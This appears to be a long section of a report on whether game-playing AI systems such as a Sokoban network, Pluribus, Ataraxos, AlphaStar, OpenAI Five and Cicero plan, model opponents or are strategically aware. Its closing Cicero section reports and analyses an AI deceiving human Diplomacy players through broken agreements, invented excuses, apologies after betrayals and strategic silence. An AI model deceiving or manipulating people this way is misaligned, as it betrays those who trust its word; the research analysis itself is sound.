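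Even within Sokoban, the network can't solve a simple zigzag level larger than 15×15 squares, however long it waits. Planned routes fade from its memory as they get longer, because training on small boards never required long ones. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain this memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzags of up to 25×25. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the repair follows from it. Other behaviour is still unexplained, including how the network decides when to switch from one box to another and why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the plan.

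Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote all three studies of the network's internal activity, so they are not fully independent. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) provides a partial check, using the work of Bush and colleagues as a test for AI scientists. Du and Chung gave a group of AI agents the research question and a trained network, but withheld the results and blocked internet access. They had divided the original findings into 11 parts, and counted a part as rediscovered only if the agents' report gave evidence for it. Over three runs, the agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 parts (75.8%).

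The agents did best at finding representations of future moves and worse at using them to change behaviour. They did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The results lend some support to the claim that the network contains plans, but they add no new architecture or game, and Chung is also an author of the original study. The language models behind the agents may have encountered that study in training. This can't fully explain the agents' results, since another research system using one of the same models recovered only 6.1%.

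### What the plans are about

The Sokoban network predicts consequences, because its plans represent where boxes will go and its weights encode the effect of a push. The interventions show that it also chooses by those predictions, although it selects routes by a rougher rule than their expected reward. It meets the close-enough standard on levels like those it trained on. The evidence of planning is more complete for this network than for Leela's, because researchers have followed the plan from its first squares to the agent's move.

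The Sokoban network learned to plan through model-free training, so calling an agent "model-free" doesn't prove that it acts only from habit. The result doesn't show how often such training produces a planner. Sokoban favours planning because it has too many levels for an agent to rely on stored responses, and a single careless push can lose the agent most of its reward.

The network models walls, boxes, targets and the figure that pushes the boxes. Only that figure represents the agent, and it is a piece on the board. Like AlphaZero and MuZero, the network has no model of its own hardware or operators, so it is not strategically aware.

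The network's habit of walking in circles is more relevant to Carlsmith's question about computing power than anything AlphaZero does, because it gives the network more time to compute. In training, walking in circles before a difficult push led to more solved levels and therefore more reward. So the network could have learned the habit without representing its own computation, just as an animal can learn to rest before a climb without knowing anything about muscles.

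## Pluribus: bluffing in poker

Poker, unlike chess and Sokoban, involves hidden information, because players can't see each other's cards. Good players sometimes bluff, betting on a weak hand in the hope that better hands will fold. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, bluffs well enough to beat professionals without any model of the people it plays, even though bluffing seems to require insight into other people.

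Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages. In each of four betting rounds, players can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet) or raise. The last player left, or the one with the best hand at the end, wins the pot.

### How often to bluff

A much simpler game shows why bluffing arises. Ferguson and Ferguson solve a general version of it in *The Endgame in Poker*. The pot holds 1 chip. The first player, the bettor, has a winning hand with probability 1/4, and only the bettor knows whether the hand wins. The bettor can check, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet 1 chip. After a bet, the second player, the caller, can fold or call by adding 1 chip.

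The bettor should always bet a winning hand, so the only open question is how often to bet a losing one. Let x be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling gains 2 chips (the pot and the bet) against a bluff and loses 1 chip otherwise:

value of calling = 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1

Folding is worth 0 to the caller. If x is above 1/3, the caller should always call, and every bluff loses a chip. If x is below 1/3, the caller should always fold, and winning hands earn only the pot. In balanced play, one third of bets are therefore bluffs.

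Now let c be the share of bets that the caller calls. A bluff gains the pot if the caller folds and loses 1 chip if not:

value of bluffing = (1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

Checking a losing hand is worth 0. If c, the probability that the opponent calls, is below 1/2, the bettor should bluff with every losing hand. If c is above 1/2, the bettor should never bluff. In balanced play, the opponent calls half the time.

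To reach the right share of bluffs, the bettor bets one losing hand in six. Bluffs then make up 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8 of all hands, half as many as the winning hands. A bettor who never bluffs earns an average of 0.25 chips per hand once the caller learns to fold every time, while the balanced bettor earns 0.375. The bluffs only break even, but because of them the caller pays to see half of the winning hands.

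Neither number depends on what the opponent is thinking. Both follow from the sizes of the pot and the bet, on the assumption that the opponent would take advantage of any imbalance. The caller doesn't even need to hold a false belief, since someone who knows that exactly one bet in three is a bluff still can't do any better. (Deception in conversation, which comes up with the Diplomacy program Cicero, is a different matter.)

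### Why ordinary tree search fails

AlphaZero's search gives each position a value and favours moves that lead to high values. This method fails in the one-round game. When the caller calls half the time, betting and checking a losing hand are both worth exactly 0, so comparing their values gives the search no reason to bluff one time in six rather than every time. Bluffing every time does no harm until the caller notices and starts calling every bet.

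The value of a bluff thus depends on how often the player bluffs. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy, but the opponent can switch to paper. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) notes that the value of a situation in such games also depends on the strategies the players used before they reached it, because those strategies determine what each action revealed.

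One solution is to make beliefs part of the position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) describes a game where only a referee sees the players' private cards. On each turn, a player announces how likely it would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then calculate how likely each player is to hold each card. If the players' strategies are common knowledge, this game is equivalent to the original, but no player has private information. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a position that includes these card probabilities has a single value that a search can use. The team's program, ReBeL, used this method to beat a top professional at two-player poker.

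### A base strategy from self-play

Pluribus, which came first, starts from a precomputed strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. It learned this strategy from self-play, beginning with random moves and using no human games. The algorithm is counterfactual regret minimisation. In each round of training, the program deals a hand, plays it with the current strategies, and goes back over one player's decisions to work out what the alternatives would have earned. It can do this because it knows every player's strategy. For each action a, it keeps a running total called the regret:

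R(a) ← R(a) + v(a) − v

Here v(a) is the value of taking action a, and v is the average value of the current strategy at that decision. The program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the total regrets are 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, it raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds.

In the one-round game, this procedure produces bluffing by itself. If the bettor starts by betting every losing hand, three quarters of bets are bluffs, so calling earns an average of 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25 chips and the regret for not calling grows. Once the caller calls more than half the time, bluffs lose money and the bettor bluffs less. When bluffs fall below a third of bets, calling loses money and the caller folds more often. The strategies may keep swinging, but their averages approach the balanced numbers.

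In every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages converge in this way to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in such a game can't lose on average if the players take turns in each role. With six players, neither the convergence nor the protection against losing is guaranteed, so Brown and Sandholm chose a practical goal, to beat strong humans consistently.

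Full no-limit poker has far too many situations to handle separately, so the blueprint allows at most 14 raise sizes at any decision, and after the first betting round it sorts all card combinations in each round into 200 groups. Computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent. Because the blueprint is a large table with no neural network, Pluribus is not strictly a deep reinforcement-learning agent, although it learned by self-play as AlphaZero did.

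### Search when opponents can change strategy

Pluribus usually follows the blueprint in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches for a better strategy before it acts.

Pluribus starts its search with a probability, for every player, of each of the 1,326 possible combinations of two private cards. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule at the end of each round (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). In the one-round game, the probability that a balanced bettor has a winning hand is 1/4 before a bet and (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3 after it. This calculation requires knowing how the opponent plays each hand. Pluribus doesn't know that, so it assumes its opponents have followed the strategy it computed itself.

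Pluribus also tracks what an observer would believe about its cards. It works out how it would act with every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has. If it planned only for its real hand, it might bet only when that hand was excellent, and the other players would learn to fold when it bet.

Early in a hand, the search stops before the end. An ordinary search would put a single fixed value at that point. Pluribus instead lets every remaining player choose among four continuations:

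- the blueprint itself
- the blueprint with the probability of folding multiplied by five
- the blueprint with the probability of calling multiplied by five
- the blueprint with the probability of raising multiplied by five

The program rescales the probabilities so they still sum to one. Players must make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart, so they can't tailor it to cards they haven't seen. If the searcher bluffs too much, its opponents can switch to the version of their strategy that calls more, and the search moves away from bluffing that often.

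*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) introduced this method for two players. In that version only the opponent could switch, which made the program too cautious, so Pluribus lets the searcher switch as well. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computation and memory required by a factor of at least 100,000. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds on two ordinary processors.

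### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, it played against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, a co-author of the endgame analysis, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The win rates are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet of $100, so the first win rate is worth about $4.77 per hand.

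| Format | Hands | Pluribus's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | −1 to 97 |
| One professional, five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 3 to 62 |

The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate, and the first just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning (a one-tailed test) and obtained p-values of 0.028 and 0.014. Both experiments favor Pluribus, so it is fairly safe to conclude that it was stronger than these players, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. Even this precision depended on a statistical technique that removes much of the luck, cutting the variance by a factor of about nine. Without it, equally precise results would have required roughly 90,000 hands per format.

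The professionals had some opportunity to look for weaknesses. In the first format, they played over 12 days under fixed aliases, and the researchers did not hide which player was Pluribus. But the search is not guaranteed to resist exploitation. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that searches of this type sometimes produce highly exploitable strategies, and they modified theirs to reduce the risk. Matches against people are a weaker test of exploitability than matches against an adversary trained specifically to beat the system, like the one that beat KataGo.

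### Possible hands and particular people

Pluribus reasons about which cards an opponent might hold, but not about that opponent's habits. Suppose the bettor in the one-round game never bluffs. A balanced caller still calls half the bets and loses a chip on each call, so the bettor earns 0.375 chips per hand, the same as a perfect player would. A caller who noticed the habit would always fold, reducing the bettor's earnings to 0.25 chips per hand.

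Pluribus behaves like the balanced caller. It plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' habits, and it has no information about who they are. Even the four continuations are variations on its own blueprint, not based on how any particular person plays. Brown and Sandholm chose this approach for practical reasons. A program that departs from balanced play to exploit an opponent usually becomes exploitable itself, and the methods available in 2019 needed too many hands to learn an opponent's weaknesses.

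### Stratego

The strongest recent result in a hidden-information game is in Stratego, and it uses the same approach on a much larger scale. In this board wargame, each player arranges 40 pieces whose types the opponent can't see. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in hold'em, and the most successful poker methods need more computation as that number grows.

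*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego. Before each move, a neural network trained on self-play games generates a sample of plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, instead of keeping a probability for every arrangement. Ataraxos plays out its candidate moves under each sampled arrangement and estimates how good the results are. It then shifts its move probabilities towards the better moves, using the same kind of update as in training, and picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

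Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could study its play between games. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Training cost less than $8,000, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* (2026) reports that Ataraxos uses some popular bluffs less often than people do.

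Like Pluribus, Ataraxos can beat a person without modelling that person. The network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces was trained only on games Ataraxos played against itself, so it estimates which pieces Ataraxos would have if it were playing the opponent's side.

### What Pluribus plans with

Pluribus predicts consequences by playing out the rest of a hand with the exact rules and an assumed strategy for each player. After the first betting round, it uses those predictions to choose its actions. In the first round, it mostly relies on amortized planning stored in a table. Pluribus is a planner by Carlsmith's definition. Because it deliberately randomizes its actions, an observer who treats it as a planner can estimate how often it will bluff in a given situation, but not whether it is bluffing now.

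Pluribus's model covers the cards, the bets and the chips in a single hand. In ordinary poker, a large stack of chips is a kind of power, because it lets a player survive losses and make bigger bets later. In these experiments, every player began each hand with $10,000, so accumulating chips gave Pluribus no advantage in later hands.

Unlike AlphaZero, Pluribus models one aspect of itself, which is what others could infer about it from its behaviour. But those inferences concern only which two cards it holds. It models the people at the table only as players who hold cards and make bets. Like AlphaZero, Pluribus can't represent anyone switching it off, so it has no strategic awareness.

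## AlphaStar: long strategies without search

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a war game in which a decision made in the second minute may not help until the tenth. It carries out strategies of that length without search. A neural network picks each action based on what AlphaStar has observed so far, and no component simulates what will happen afterwards. Carlsmith left open whether this counts as planning.

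In a standard match, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the players use to construct buildings, train troops and research better technology. A player who loses every building loses the match. Both players act at the same time. Each sees only the enemy units within sight of their own, so they have to scout. A match lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities.

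### Learning from people, then from winning

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained the network to imitate people by predicting each action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. For most of these games, the network also received z, a summary of the player's strategy that included the first 20 buildings and units. After further training on 16,000 wins by very strong players, it was already better than 84% of ranked players.

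Model-free reinforcement learning came next. The agent played other agents and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for late results, as in AlphaZero's training. One of the training rules used a value function to decide how far to trace credit for an action:

G = r + (G at the next step), if the next action was at least as good as average

G = r + (value of the next state), otherwise

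Suppose a good opening leads to a position with a value of 0.2, and the agent then blunders and loses. The rule scores the opening at 0.2 instead of −1, so the blunder doesn't count against it. This lets training reinforce the early steps of a long strategy without simulating the future.

During training, the value function was also given information from the opponent's side of the game. Without that information, the agent's average win rate against a fixed set of opponents fell from 82% to 22%. AlphaStar doesn't use the value function during play, so the one component explicitly trained to predict the game's outcome doesn't help choose its actions.

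Human games kept influencing the agent throughout. It paid a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices, and in some games it earned extra reward for following a strategy z taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues measured what each use of human data added, in shorter training runs on one map:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
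| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scores 418 on this scale, higher than the agent that learned without human games. Vinyals and colleagues explain that exploration is so hard because an agent that fights well with ground troops will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, which it doesn't yet know how to use. To find out that aircraft are worth building, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance.

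### A league of opponents

StarCraft strategies can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that trains only against its current self may go round such a cycle and forget how to beat strategies it has left behind. AlphaStar therefore trained in a league, a growing collection of agents that includes frozen copies of earlier versions. The league had three kinds of learner:

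- Main agents play against themselves and everyone else in the league. AlphaStar is the final set of main agents, one for each of the game's three races.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for strategies that nobody in the league can beat.

An exploiter can specialise in a single trick, and after it joins the league the main agents have to learn to beat that trick. Main exploiters then start again from the imitator, which encourages them to find a different trick.

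Main agents meet difficult opponents more often. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the league picks that opponent with a probability proportional to

f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

where p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. It never meets an opponent it always beats.

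Twelve learners trained for 44 days and left almost 900 frozen players in the league. In the shorter runs, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the exploiters add significantly to the cost of training. The exploiters also don't eliminate weaknesses permanently. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a smaller league that ran for 57 days, the main agent kept improving but the exploiters could still catch up with it.

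### Ready for opponents without a model of them

AlphaStar learns in the league to respond to different kinds of opponent, although no part of the program is built to predict what an opponent will do. Suppose some opponents in the league attack early and others build up their economy. If the agent builds defences, it wins 80% of games against early attackers and 45% against slower opponents. Without defences, it wins 20% and 60%. Early attackers rarely build a second base, so the agent sends a scout to look for one.

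| What the scout finds | Share of these opponents who attack early | Win rate with defences | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second base | 60% | 66% | 36% |
| A second base | 5% | 47% | 58% |

Training reinforces whichever action wins more, so the network learns to build defences when the scout finds no second base. It never has to calculate the 60%, which reflects the mix of opponents in the league. Pluribus, by contrast, explicitly calculates how likely each hand is. AlphaStar's network may have learned to use its memory to track what kind of opponent it faces, but the training does not require this.

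The range of strategies in the league limits how good a response learned this way can be. Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 agents kept out of the league, each trained to follow a particular strategy such as early aircraft. The main agents beat more of these held-out agents as training went on. This is a fairly mild test of novelty, because the human games that AlphaStar imitated probably include well-known strategies like these.

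### Matches against people

AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and received no information about who its opponents were. It won 61 of 90 games in the final evaluation and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of ranked players.

Its speed was limited. AlphaStar could take at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds, and about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. It also had to move a camera around the map, as people do, to see an area fully. Dario Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project, judged its control excellent but not superhuman. (An earlier version with looser limits had won all ten of its games against Wünsch and another professional in December 2018.)

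Fast reactions don't seem to explain the result. In the shorter runs, removing the limit on actions lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that more of the agent's learning then went into controlling individual units and less into varied strategies.

### Planning or stored responses?

The main reason to think that AlphaStar plans is that its choices can take a long time to bring benefits. Workers and research use resources that could have gone to troops, so an agent trained to maximize only the next minute's results would neglect them. Reinforcement learning took AlphaStar from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2%, so it does more than copy the people it imitated. In its ranked matches nobody gave it a strategy, so it had to choose an opening and build the right army for it. The network's memory lasts the whole game and could hold a plan.

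But a strategy can be long even if nothing represents how it ends. Imagine a player with four rules:

1. With no barracks, build one.
2. With a barracks but no factory, build a factory.
3. With a factory but no starport, build a starport.
4. With a starport, build aircraft and attack.

The air attack takes minutes to prepare and looks patient, but each rule depends only on the current state of the base, which shows how far the strategy has progressed. *TStarBot-X* lists similar responses for its own game, such as training a unit called a Viper after seeing many of the enemy's Lurkers. AlphaStar could have learned thousands of such rules from human players, who did the planning, and reinforcement learning could have kept the ones that win.

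The poor results without human games support this explanation only weakly. They show that AlphaStar needed human games to discover good strategies, but not how the finished network carries those strategies out. A network might also imitate human planners by learning to plan. The Sokoban network learned to plan from rewards alone.

An agent with many stored rules might meet Carlsmith's close-enough standard in familiar situations, so unfamiliar ones are a better test. Suppose every training map has a land route between the bases, and AlphaStar then plays on a map where water separates them. A planner whose model includes the water would prepare aircraft from the start, while an agent with stored rules might build a ground army and send it to the shore. The ranked matches included no such test. The game's publisher had changed the set of maps a few weeks earlier, and the team played only on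 the four maps AlphaStar had already trained on.

The methods researchers used on the Sokoban network could provide two kinds of internal evidence that would also help. Probes might predict an air attack from AlphaStar's activations minutes before it happens, and do so better than the same probes on the raw observations. Researchers might then replace "air attack" with "ground attack" in the activations and find that AlphaStar changes its whole sequence of buildings to match. No published study seems to have done either for AlphaStar.

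### Looking inside OpenAI Five

The closest comparison is OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a structure in the other's base. Like AlphaStar, it is a model-free agent with a memory and no search. Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained it by self-play for ten months, and it then beat the world champions 2–0 (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). It did not need a league or a human strategy to follow, but its engineers scripted some decisions, including which items to buy, and rewarded it for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources.

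Games last about 45 minutes, or 20,000 of the agent's steps. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with a reward horizon of 6 to 12 minutes instead of 3, it won more often. Training can therefore link actions to results several minutes away, but this doesn't show whether the network represents those results when it acts. Berner's team likewise asked whether the agent plans to attack one of the game's defensive towers or just does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

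Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for an answer in the network's memory. They trained small networks, called decoders, to predict events such as the destruction of a building. For an event T steps away, the target was

y = γᵀ, with γ = 1 − 1/900

so the target is 1 just before the event and about 0.61 a minute earlier. On 1,000 self-play games, they could often predict a team's next objective 30 to 90 seconds ahead, and decoders applied to later versions of the agent could see further. In the first match against the champions, two heroes approached a tower and the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose. Then enemy heroes chased them away, and it fell to zero.

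Raiman and colleagues call this evidence of planning, but it is weaker than the evidence from Sokoban. Their decoders are more powerful than linear probes, so the decoders themselves may have computed the likely future. The study included no comparison with decoders trained on the raw game state, and no intervention on the agent's internal state. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, which can't be part of OpenAI Five's own plan. At least some of what they read from the agent is therefore a forecast, or just a good description of the present.

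In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to predict the next five actions of several Sokoban agents. Access to the agents' internal activations helped moderately for a network of the kind that seems to plan, but also for IMPALA, an agent they classed as non-planning. Chung and colleagues note that activations may contain a plan or may simply be easier to learn from than the raw board.

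A failed search for plans would also be hard to interpret, because the probes might have tested for the wrong concepts. When Bush and colleagues moved from Sokoban to a simplified Pacman, they found little sign of the concept they had decoded in Sokoban. They had to experiment to find another that their probes could decode, and they suspect that even this one only correlates with the concept the agent uses to plan. StarCraft offers far more candidate concepts than either game.

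OpenAI Five has the better record in unfamiliar situations. Berner and colleagues opened it to the public for four days to see whether creative play could consistently exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although 3,140 of its wins came from opponents who abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. This is good evidence of robust play, but training had randomised the heroes and items, and a broad enough set of stored responses could also cope with most human opponents.

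| Evidence | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Future events readable from the network | No study found | Yes, 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but without a raw-input control |
| Intervention that changes the strategy | No study found | No study found |
| Play in unfamiliar situations | New opponents, but familiar maps | New opponents with many styles of play |

### What AlphaStar models

During training, AlphaStar's value function predicts whether the agent will win. We don't know whether the policy network makes its own predictions during play, or whether it uses them to choose actions. The success of AlphaStar's long strategies makes some internal forecasting plausible, but Carlsmith's caution still seems right.

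Any such predictions could cover only StarCraft's economies, armies, maps and other parts of the game, because AlphaStar learned only from recordings of StarCraft and matches against other agents. It builds up an economy in the game because resources help with almost any way of winning, much as AlphaGo Zero pursued territory.

AlphaStar does have to ration its limited actions and attention, and with each action it chooses how long to wait before observing the game again. Like the Sokoban network's circling, this behavior doesn't require a model of the computer the agent runs on, and no action in the game would make that computer faster. Its opponents on Battle.net were people, but it observed them only as enemy units on a map. It could not have learned from its training that someone might switch it off, so AlphaStar isn't strategically aware, whether or not it plans.

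## Cicero: negotiation and planning in Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy usually need other people's help and have to ask for it, whereas a poker player can win without talking to anyone. Cicero, a program from Meta, negotiates in English with human players and plans its moves partly by predicting how they will respond. It therefore needs a model of how people behave, which the poker program Pluribus did not need.

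### Promises that bind nobody

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres, which determine how many armies and fleets a player can maintain. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright.

On each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. If two sides have equal support, neither advances, so a player can seldom make progress alone. Allies can promise support and then attack each other, because no agreement is binding.

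Most games end without an outright winner. Cicero's games stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of their number of centres. If the final counts are 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the leader holds 29% of the centres and gets 100/230, or 43%, of the score.

Self-play alone doesn't prepare a program to play Diplomacy with humans, because when players have to cooperate, copies of a program may settle on customs that no human shares. Meta's researchers had already seen this in Diplomacy without conversation, where a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly among several humans.

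### One turn, step by step

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a program with two main parts. A planning module chooses moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion weights writes messages. The researchers trained the language model on internet text and then on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 online games.

In one example from the Cicero paper, Cicero plays France and has just offered England a truce. It first has to predict England's orders. A network trained on human games takes in the board and the conversation and gives a probability to each set of orders England might submit. These probabilities are called the anchor policy, τ. If England has agreed to withdraw, τ gives withdrawal a high probability, because people who write such messages usually do withdraw.

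Imitation alone would make Cicero too trusting, so it adjusts the forecast with an algorithm called piKL. This assumes that players want a high score but don't stray too far from human habits. At each round of the calculation, the probability of a set of orders a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here Q(a) is the average score a player can expect from those orders, and λ sets the weight given to habit. Suppose τ gives a 90% chance that England withdraws and a 10% chance that it attacks, and the expected scores are 0.15 for withdrawing and 0.18 for attacking.

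| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.03 | 23% |
| 0.003 | More than 99% |

Because England's degree of opportunism is unknown, Cicero averages its forecasts over six values of λ, which run from 0.001 to 0.3 before an adjustment for how uncertain the position is. Without that adjustment, the average forecast probability of an attack here is about 53%. Cicero gives a promise less weight when breaking it would benefit the player who made it, but has no separate test for whether England is lying.

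Cicero estimates Q by simulating one turn of orders and using a value network to predict the final score from the resulting position. The value network learned from self-play that penalised departures from human play. The self-play included no conversations because simulating them would have taken too much computation. Cicero also makes a separate forecast for each opponent, based on its conversation with that player, since the other players can't see that conversation.

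Cicero then chooses its own orders by maximising

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(a)

where τ(a) is now the probability that a human in Cicero's place would submit those orders after the same conversation. The second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has said, but it is small. If the orders under discussion have a probability of 0.5 and a surprise attack has a probability of 0.01, the attack loses 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012. An average player's score is 0.143. Cicero will therefore abandon the agreed orders if the attack raises its expected score by slightly more than one percentage point.

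In the truce example, Cicero's plan depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85% confidence that England's fleet would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet as promised. When England refused, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90% confidence and attacked first. When England demanded that Cicero also leave two territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies where they could defend the coast.

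To produce a message, the planner then passes the language model an intent, which consists of the orders Cicero plans for itself and the orders it will propose to the recipient. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero considers only proposals that the recipient is fairly likely to accept and that a person might plausibly make, then picks the one that is best for itself. Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% from a version that received no intents.

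Several filters then screen each draft. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, and in Cicero's tournament games they rejected 53% of drafts. Another filter rejects drafts that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third predicts how each draft would change the recipient's orders and therefore Cicero's expected score. If eight drafts differ enough in expected score, which happens about 15% of the time, Cicero discards the worst three.

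Cicero repeats its planning whenever it sends or receives a message. When the negotiation period ends, it submits the most recent plan.

### The league games

Between August and October 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It played against 82 people and sent them 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

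The website told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these particular games included a program. No message sent during the games suggested that anyone had noticed. The short negotiation periods probably helped Cicero go undetected, because longer formats allow more detailed conversations in which mistakes would be easier to spot.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based each message on the orders Cicero planned to submit, partly because honest messages make coordination easier. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined the game records and called Cicero an expert liar. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, a definition that doesn't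 require the system to have beliefs or desires.

They give several examples:

- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany when England was convinced.
- Also as France, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards suggested to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
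- After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked where it had been. Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

The second and third examples could come from a program that never misstates its current plan. Suppose Cicero plans to support Germany's move into Belgium and tells Germany so. Two minutes later, England offers to help Cicero take Belgium instead, which raises Cicero's expected score by two percentage points. If the penalty for abandoning the first plan is 1.2 points, as in the earlier calculation, Cicero switches. Its message to Germany was true when it was sent, but Germany still loses Belgium. Park and colleagues point out that an honest commitment must be sincere when it is made and must also be kept. Cicero was designed to meet only the first condition.

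Cicero made the arrangement with Germany before it reassured England, so, as Park and colleagues note, a change of plan does not explain the North Sea example. A long-term plan to deceive England could explain it, but so could imitation of human players. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitates people fills in the later turns of each intent. A promise about what France would do if someone invaded later could therefore be an imitation of what people write in that situation, including when they are lying. Cicero's developers removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from the data used to train the model that labelled messages with intents, but the language model still learned from the full set of conversations.

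The filters also make some kinds of deception more likely. Suppose Cicero is about to attack England and has drafted three possible messages to it. The first announces the attack, and the value filter would probably discard it because England would defend itself. The second promises peace, and the filter for contradictions should reject it, though that filter caught only 65% of contradictions in a small test. The third asks what England thinks of Russia, which passes both filters and leaves England unprepared.

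Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes something similar in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero was about to betray a player, every honest draft failed the value check, so it stopped writing to that player. After a move an ally would dislike, it often began the next turn by apologising for not having seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumes it learned this excuse from people, who often use it after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse and went on cooperating, with Cicero now in a better position.

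Neither the apology nor the girlfriend message was part of a plan, because an intent can contain only orders. According to the supplementary materials, the language model tended to invent details about its personal life, and the team blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this. The girlfriend message is therefore weak evidence of strategic deception. The silences are better evidence, because Cicero withheld information based on its predicted effect on the other player. "Largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero said about its current orders, but it would mislead anybody deciding whether to rely on Cicero as an ally.

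A false promise in Diplomacy helps only if somebody believes it, whereas a balanced bluff in poker works even if everyone knows how often the player bluffs.
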